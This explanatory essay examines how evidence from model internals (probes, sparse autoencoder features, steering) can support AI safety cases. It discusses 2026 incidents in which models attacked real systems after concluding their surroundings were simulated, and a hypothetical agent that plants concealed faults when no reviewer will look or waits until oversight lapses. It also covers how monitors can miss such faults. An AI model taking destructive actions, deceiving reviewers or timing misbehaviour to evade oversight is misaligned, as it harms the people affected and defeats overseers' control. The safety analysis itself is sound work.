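Investigators can often reconstruct a model's activations even if nobody saved them. The activations depend on the weights and the text the model has read, so running the same text through the same weights gives nearly the same numbers. METR could not do this because it lacked access to OpenAI's main model. If an agent has falsified its transcript, the reconstruction produces activations for the false text. In long runs, software replaces earlier parts of the transcript with summaries, as happened twice to Mythos 5, so investigators need every version that the model read.

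Reconstructing what the model would have done next is harder. The research model's decision to stop in the original transcript is less reassuring than it looked, because when Anthropic replayed the transcript from that point for up to ten actions, the model stopped in only 5.5 per cent of runs. If it had an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions, it would have stopped within 500 actions about 94 per cent of the time. But if whatever kept it going in one stretch also kept it going in the next, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

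Another problem with full re-enactments is that they really are simulations. In Anthropic's version of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, Opus 5 in 31 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent. In every harmful run, the model had concluded, this time correctly, that at least part of its surroundings was fake. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the incident because it recognised the simulation too readily. In their separate set of 100 scenarios, it usually wrote that its tools' results were fabricated. Newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 in these scenarios, but they also recognised them as alignment tests more often, so the institute could not confidently attribute the drop to better alignment.

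Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, even when the model writes that nothing is real. This seems sensible after incidents in which models described real people as not real.

Knowing the outcome also affects how investigators read internal evidence. Someone who knows that the internet was real is more likely to notice descriptions containing the word "real". In a fairer test, investigators would see a mix of unlabeled descriptions from the incident and from harmless runs, and try to identify which came from the incident.

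Before the incidents, Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware that these actions were transgressive. The finding did not show how far Mythos 5 would go when a task had no permitted solution, and the same document rated the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, so it was a less clear warning than it may seem after the incidents. Anthropic had never tested the model on a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether the surroundings were real.

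## Where the argument from internals to harm breaks, and what would repair it

The early warning about Mythos 5 was not specific enough to predict the 2026 incidents, and the other attempts to use findings about model internals also have gaps.

| Case | Internal finding | Role | Highest level reached | Weakest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse's proposed monitor | Dangerous features stay inactive | Direct evidence | Internal finding (a proposal only) | Sabotage may not need those features |
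| Proofs for a toy model | The circuit limits how often the model can be wrong | Direct evidence | Model behaviour | Defining and bounding harmful errors in a real system |
| Steering experiments | "Toxic persona" and "desperate" directions cause misbehaviour | Direct evidence | Model behaviour, in tests | From the laboratory to ordinary use |
| Auditing games | Internal tools sometimes help auditors find a planted fault | Check on audits | Model behaviour | From planted faults to natural ones |
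| Suppressed test recognition | Claude misbehaves more when steered away from it | Check on tests | Model behaviour, in tests | Whether steering removed only the recognition |
| Claude Opus 4.6 risk report | Weeks of searching revealed no hidden goal | Direct evidence, alongside much else | Model behaviour | The search's unknown detection rate |
| Activation monitors | A probe separates attacks from harmless requests | Safeguard | Hazardous system state | Unfamiliar inputs and slow responses |
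| 2026 incidents | Mythos 5's activations sometimes signalled that the internet was real | Direct evidence about one episode | Harm | Whether that signal affected its actions |

Most of these findings are evidence only about the model's behaviour. Activation monitors also affect what happens outside the model, because software or people act on their alarms. The incident investigators could connect their findings to real harm because they already knew from records and transcripts that it had happened. Evidence from activations does not establish a hazard by itself in any of the eight cases.

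### A wrong or partial label

A label such as "deception" may be wrong, or may describe only some of what the feature responds to. Barez and colleagues list several faults of sparse autoencoders that can make a label misleading. An autoencoder may split one concept among several narrow features. A narrow feature may also absorb cases from a general one, so the general feature stays inactive where its label suggests it should be active. Retraining the same autoencoder from a different random start may also produce different features.

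Absorption could be especially dangerous for RobotCorp. If a narrow feature for misleading code comments sometimes activated instead of the "deception" feature, the engineer could see no "deception" activity and wrongly conclude that the agent's code contained nothing deceptive.

Barez and colleagues propose a common framework for evaluating interpretability claims, and cite recent calls for those claims to be falsifiable and reproducible. To make her label falsifiable, RobotCorp's engineer can write down in advance which code should activate the feature. She could have the agent write four kinds of collision stop, with and without a concealed fault, and with and without handling of false sensor readings. If the label is right, the feature will be more active whenever the code contains a concealed fault. If it is more active whenever the code handles false readings, it is responding to the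 subject matter. She can repeat the test with a second dictionary, trained from a different random start, to see whether the result is reproducible.

Even if the label is correct, the feature may not affect the code. The survey includes necessity, sufficiency and causal abstraction among the basic ideas of causal inference. Causal abstraction is a demanding standard because an explanation has to predict what happens when researchers change the corresponding part of the network. Suppose the engineer thinks the agent works out whether anyone will review its code, and plants a fault only if nobody will. She can copy the activations that represent "no reviewer" from one task into another that has a reviewer. If her explanation is right, the agent should now plant a fault. If its code doesn't change, either the explanation is wrong or she copied activations that the agent doesn't use.

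Probes need a similar check, because a sufficiently complicated probe may learn to work out the answer itself even if the model never does. Researchers can train a second probe of the same design on random answers. If it learns those almost as well, the first probe's success on the real answers is poor evidence about the model.

These tests are fairly easy to run, because the engineer can repeat them as often as she likes without putting anybody at risk.

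### An effect that appears only in the laboratory

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when the company gave its staff limited access to a model trained for long-running tasks, the model failed in ways that the tests before deployment had not captured. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It found that improving the model on these tests led to safer behaviour in production. OpenAI says that an evaluation is most useful when it reflects the mix and length of the tasks a model does in real use.

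That result is valuable because it connects a test score to later events. Interpretability findings need the same kind of confirmation. RobotCorp could let its agent work on real requirements for several months, without putting the code into any product, and record how active the "deception" feature becomes. The engineer could then steer new runs to the recorded levels and count the faults. If faults increase only far above those levels, the laboratory effect is real but has little bearing on the product.

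A trial like this can also give an estimated upper limit on how often a fault occurs. If RobotCorp finds no deliberate fault in 3,000 tasks, it can be about 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. This assumes that later work resembles the trial, that the company would recognise such a fault and that the agent does not treat the trial as a test. A developer can use internal evidence to check the last assumption.

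### Other routes to the same behaviour

A red team can test whether a behaviour depends on a feature by trying to produce the behaviour while the feature is inactive. Suppose RobotCorp's red team gets the agent to plant 40 concealed faults, and the "deception" feature is active for only 30 of them. The other 10 show that the agent has another way to plant faults, and the engineer can study those cases to identify it.

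The company can also use these figures to decide how much an inactive feature should reassure it. In this example, the feature is inactive for 25 per cent of deliberate faults. If it is also inactive for 95 per cent of honest changes, inactivity is 3.8 times as likely for an honest change as for a deliberate fault. For a change that had a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a deliberate fault, seeing no activity would reduce the chance to about 1 in 3,800, which is useful but far from ruling the fault out.

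No red team can show that it has found every route, so the company still needs a safeguard outside the model if a missed route would be unacceptable.

### Tools, memory and other agents

An interpretability finding usually concerns one model at one moment, but harm can develop across several sessions or agents. *Safety Cases* recommends first assessing how each part of a system could cause an unacceptable outcome by itself, then how the parts could cause one together.

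Suppose one of RobotCorp's agents writes a routine that returns zero when a distance sensor gives no reading. Another agent writes the collision stop and takes zero to mean that nothing is nearby. Each routine passes its own tests, but when the sensor fails, the arm keeps moving. Even a perfect deception monitor would not have raised an alarm, because neither agent tried to deceive anyone.

To find such problems, RobotCorp has to test the assembled system with the same tools, stored notes and number of agents it will use in practice. It can put a false statement into the agents' shared notes and see whether later sessions rely on it, then run the same tasks without shared notes for comparison. Activations may help the engineer trace how the error spread, for example by indicating whether an agent doubted the note before using it. But she needs the whole-system test to find out whether the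 error reaches a robot.

### People and safeguards that interrupt the path

A safety case may not need a model to behave perfectly. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) makes four main claims: the agent has become good at a debate game, good performance in the game implies that the agent is mostly honest, the agent will not become much less honest during deployment, and the deployment context tolerates some errors. Someone arguing from a model's internals also needs to establish which errors the rest of the system can tolerate. For example, RobotCorp can probably tolerate a misleading comment in its code, but not a failed collision stop.

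The company can run drills to measure how well people interrupt the path. It could add known faults to the ordinary review queue, without telling the reviewers which changes contain them, and block those changes from reaching any robot. The results would show how many faults the reviewers catch and how long they take. Drills should also include alarms at night and at weekends, when the response may be slower.

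For the RobotCorp case, Barrett and colleagues identify three timing problems with what they call the take-down claim. Time passes between detection and response, the agent's capabilities may grow while the claim is in force, and some code may already be in shipped products. A better probe does not solve the last problem. RobotCorp needs a record of which robots run which code, and a way to update or stop them.

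### Tracing a hazard through the system

The tests so far start with the model or its safeguards. Hazard analysis instead works back from the injury to its causes, so it also finds sequences of events in which the model does nothing unusual.

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats accidents as failures of control. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, then map who or what controls each part of the system. At RobotCorp, managers set the agent's permissions, the agent changes the code, reviewers accept or reject the changes, and the finished software controls the arm. For each controller, the analysts consider four ways its actions could be unsafe.

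| Type of unsafe control | Example at RobotCorp | What activations could add |
|---|---|---|
| A necessary action is missing | The agent notices an unreliable sensor but does not report it | Evidence that it noticed |
| An action is unsafe | The agent submits a stop routine that fails on some readings | Evidence of whether it knew |
| An action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The company recalls the routine only after an injury | Perhaps an earlier alarm |
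| An action ends too soon or lasts too long | A reviewer stops reading halfway through a long change | Nothing |

The analysts then look for reasons why a controller might act this way. A common one is a mistaken picture of what it is controlling. Interpretability can help find such mistakes, because researchers can look in an agent's activations for its picture of its surroundings. In one of the 2026 incidents, an Anthropic research model attacked a real system after concluding that the internet was a replica. People can be mistaken too. For example, RobotCorp's reviewers may believe that an automated tool has tested the collision stop with a failed sensor when no tool has.

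A fault tree starts from one event and branches down into its possible causes. An AND gate joins conditions that must all occur, and an OR gate joins alternatives, any of which is enough. Part of a fault tree for RobotCorp would look like this:

- The arm strikes a worker if the worker is within reach AND the collision stop fails AND the physical protections fail.
- The collision stop fails if faulty code is running when the sensors give certain readings, OR if the hardware breaks.
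- Faulty code reaches a robot if somebody or something introduces a fault AND every check misses it.
- The fault may come from deliberate deception OR an honest mistake OR a wrong requirement.

The "deception" feature is directly relevant to only one of these causes. The company can use invented figures to estimate how much a monitor for that feature would help.

| Source of fault | Faults in 10,000 changes | Share the checks miss | Faults that reach robots |
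|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate deception | 1 | 50% | 0.5 |
| Honest mistake | 10 | 5% | 0.5 |
| Wrong requirement | 4 | 25% | 1 |

On average, two faulty changes in 10,000 would reach a robot. A monitor that caught every deliberate fault would stop a quarter of these. A physical limit that worked 99 times in 100 would prevent 99 per cent of the injuries from all three sources. But if the agent planted 100 deliberate faults in 10,000 changes, about 97 per cent of the faults that reached robots would be deliberate, and the monitor would be much more valuable. The company therefore cannot judge the monitor's value without estimating how often the agent deceives.

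Fault trees also show where a shared cause could disable two safeguards. Suppose the physical limit and the independent safety monitor each fail 1 time in 100. If their failures are independent, both fail 1 time in 10,000. If a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a shared power supply, both fail about 1 time in 1,000. An agent with permission to change both safeguards' settings would be another shared cause.

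### How confident to be in the whole chain

Suppose RobotCorp wants to claim that its feature monitor keeps deliberate faults out of its robots. The claim depends on four steps, and the company assigns a confidence level to each.

| Step | Confidence |
|---|---|
| The "deception" label is right for the code the agent writes | 90% |
| The agent cannot plant a deliberate fault without activating the feature | 80% |
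| The test results carry over to ordinary work | 70% |
| Somebody acts on the alarm before the code reaches a robot | 90% |

If the steps are independent, confidence in the whole chain is

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 0.45

The company should then be only about 45 per cent confident in its argument, although it is at least 70 per cent confident in every step. The other 55 per cent is the chance that a step fails and the argument no longer supports the claim, not the chance of an injury. Even if a step fails, the agent may still be honest, and the other safeguards may still work.

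The steps are unlikely to be independent. For example, if the engineer has mislabelled the feature, the test results are also less likely to carry over. When failures tend to occur together, the chain breaks less often than if they were independent, so confidence in the whole chain is higher than 45 per cent. It could reach 70 per cent if the other steps fail only when the test results also fail to carry over. If no two steps ever fail together, it is 30 per cent, because the chances of failure (10, 20, 30 and 10 per cent) add up to 70.

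Dependence has the opposite effect on backup safeguards. A chain fails if any step fails, but a pair of backups fails only if both do, so failures that coincide raise confidence in the chain and lower it in the backups.

The company can avoid assuming independence by estimating the probability of each step given that the earlier ones hold. For instance, it would estimate how likely the test results are to carry over if the label is right and the agent cannot avoid the feature. These estimates can be multiplied even if the steps are related.

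The company can also use these figures to decide what to work on. Raising confidence in the test results from 70 to 95 per cent would bring the total to about 62 per cent, while making the label certain would raise it only to about 50. A separate argument could help more. If RobotCorp is 90 per cent confident that its physical protections would prevent an injury, and that argument fails independently of the one about the monitor, the chance that both fail is 5.5 per cent. Barrett and colleagues point out that moving from everyday reliability to the level of aviation takes a massive increase in rigour and evidence.

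### Defeaters and simplifications that are "true enough"

Assigning a percentage to each step does not help if the argument has left out a step. Barrett and colleagues use Assurance 2.0, a method for building and examining safety cases that Bloomfield and Rushby introduced in 2021. Its aim is indefeasible confidence, meaning that no reasonably foreseeable doubt would overturn the conclusion. The method involves setting out why the claim should be true (the positive view), looking for reasons it might not be (the negative view), and considering the remaining risk and how confident people should be.

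The people who write the case record each defeater and respond to it. In the RobotCorp example, one defeater is that the agent might plant a fault without activating the "deception" feature. The company could use a red team to gather evidence against this. It could also change the system, removing the agent's permission to edit the collision stop so that the defeater no longer affects that routine. Or it could accept the remaining risk, if it can explain why that risk is small enough.

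Every safety case also contains simplifications. Barrett and colleagues borrow the term "felicitous falsehood" from the philosopher Catherine Elgin for a simplification that is not strictly true but is true enough for the decision at hand. Interpretability depends on many of these. For instance, researchers write as though a feature represents exactly one concept, or as though the part of the activations that their dictionary doesn't capture does not matter.

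Whether such a simplification is true enough depends on how the company uses it. The engineer can reasonably assume that the feature represents deception when she chooses which sessions to read first, because a mistake wastes only a few minutes. The same assumption is too weak to support a claim that no session contained deception. The company can ask how wrong the simplification could be before its decision would change. Suppose the monitor is worth running if it catches at least 60 per cent of deliberate faults, and the company's tests put the figure between 70 and 85. The company then need not settle exactly what the feature means before using the monitor, but it cannot rely on the monitor for a safety case that requires 99.9 per cent.

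Barrett and colleagues also want whoever writes the case to compare it with outside information and explain any conflict. If a neuron-level analysis of the same session found no sign of deception while the autoencoder feature was strongly active, RobotCorp could not just cite the result it preferred.

When Barrett and colleagues tried the method, looking for such weaknesses led to changes in the system and the decision as well as in the argument. A team that has trouble understanding one part of the problem can sometimes change another part instead. For example, a company that cannot establish what a feature means could restrict what its agent may do, so that less depends on the feature.

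The method also requires the person making the decision to show that they can explain the case, reason about it, predict what would happen, challenge it and revise it. They also have to record what they do not understand and whether it matters. For example, an executive deciding whether to trust the deception monitor might have to predict what would happen if the label were wrong. Barrett and colleagues devised tests of this kind, but nobody has taken them yet.

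A company that uses another developer's model, as RobotCorp does, often cannot read the model's activations. Barrett and colleagues say that such customers would benefit from component safety cases for the model, which developers do not currently make available. A safety case of this kind could include the developer's internal evidence and state the conditions under which it holds. RobotCorp would then have to check whether its own system meets those conditions.

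### What OpenAI asks of a safety case

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for successful behaviour). Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls this goal an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make such cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

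According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, the technical part of the case should cover three subjects:

- **Alignment training:** People and automated tools check the training data, and agents find and repair training environments that reward cheating. Developers also track whether the model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test.
- **Containment:** Several layers of security protect the sandbox and the research systems that host it, and red teams keep testing them. Developers store records of the agents' interactions in a form that nobody can alter.
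- **Monitoring:** Monitors should catch a high proportion of the known kinds of misalignment. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alarm within a set time, the affected training pauses automatically.

Someone outside the team that wrote the case then writes a dissent report, which describes any flaws they find and gives an independent assessment of the risk, and the training team has to respond. The report serves much the same purpose as the negative view in Assurance 2.0. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and each of them can veto the run. OpenAI also asks for a plan to pause all affected runs if a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case. The plan would set out in advance how to handle a serious defeater found after training has begun.

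IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), another Chinese news report, adds that developers should be able to identify every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading other models, so that they can remove its influence. A search of one model's activations could easily miss this influence. If a faulty model graded a second model during training, the fault may persist in the second after the developer withdraws the first.

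None of the requirements in 卜's account calls for evidence from activations. Such evidence could still help a developer meet several of them, especially the requirement to track whether the model recognises tests, since a model may recognise a test without saying so. OpenAI also wants investigators to look for the causes of serious incidents by removing suspected causes or rerunning the model from a given point. Activations could suggest which causes to test.

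OpenAI gives internal evidence a more definite role, using activation probes as the first layer of its internal monitoring. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) describes monitorability as "a core pillar" of OpenAI's safety cases. It says that people may monitor a model through its actions or activations, and that OpenAI has so far also relied on written reasoning. The study found that models with better base training, and some with changed architectures, reason better without writing anything down. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can also give models more control over the content of their written reasoning. OpenAI considers these measures imperfect, but concludes that written reasoning will become harder to use for monitoring as models become more intelligent. If so, its safety cases will have to rely more on activation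 probes.

Feakins and colleagues complain that AI safety cases pay too little attention to decisions made before release, and the guidelines partly address this. They contrast AI with aviation, where an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its development, not just because it did not crash in tests. But Feakins and colleagues object to separate safety cases for separate stages, since decisions at one stage affect the others. A case for a training run should therefore connect to the later case for deployment. In November, OpenAI took a step in this direction by describing safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment together.

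### Whether safety engineering needs a science of agents

Safety engineers developed these methods for systems such as aircraft and power stations, and they may not work for a capable AI agent. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) argues that trying to apply them to such an agent immediately raises difficult scientific problems, the same ones that researchers study in agent foundations, the theory of what agents are and how they pursue goals.

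Some of the difficulty appears in the first steps of an ordinary safety case. As Long explains, engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system. If the boundary is too small, they leave out risks they are responsible for, and if it is too large, they have to address risks they cannot control. They also state the conditions in which the system will operate, and usually consider its intended use rather than use by an adversary. These choices are manageable for a robot arm. An agent that can install software, create accounts or recruit other agents may change the boundary while it works. It may also receive tasks that nobody anticipated, and if it is scheming, the adversary is inside the system.

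Fault trees have a related problem. Engineers can measure how often a worn part fails, but a scheming agent could wait to misbehave until a particular reviewer is on holiday. Its past rate of misbehaviour would then be a poor guide to what it will do next.

A reasonable reply is that engineers can limit what an agent can do without a theory of why it acts. RobotCorp can assume that the agent plants a fault in every change and check whether the other safeguards would still protect the workers. This makes the objection much weaker for a robot with strong physical limits, but the safeguards have to be very reliable. With the invented figures above, checks that miss half of all deliberate faults would let 5,000 of 10,000 faulty changes reach robots, and a physical limit that worked 99 times in 100 would leave about 50 dangerous cases. The checks may also miss more than half, because a cleverer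 agent would get more faults past them.

The reply is weaker when nobody can list the ways an agent might cause harm, as with an agent that does open-ended research inside an AI company. Barrett and colleagues also tried their method on the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares's book about superhuman AI. They could still set out the argument and look for simplifications in it, but they found that structural and theoretical arguments may have to replace direct measurements when uncertainty is this high. The lack of a science of agents matters most in such cases. Barrett and colleagues suggest that knowing that people cannot understand a highly advanced AI may itself be useful, since a decision-maker would then know that the case for deploying it is incomplete.

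Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that decision-makers would stop if a safety case were incomplete. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so safety cases will rest on unprincipled judgements. Companies under pressure to continue may then use these cases to get dangerous models approved. Westover still wants risk assessment, and wants people to develop a science of it, but would restrict AI progress now without waiting for that science.

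Feakins and colleagues recognise the danger of a safety case that only confirms what a company wants to do, which safety engineers call "paper safety". They propose basing the case on risk management that begins before development and continues until the system is retired. This would make it harder to write a case after a decision and present it as the reason for it, but would not remove the commercial pressure that worries Westover. The leaders who can veto a training run under OpenAI's guidelines all work for OpenAI, so an unanswered defeater may not stop a run unless somebody outside the company can also stop it.
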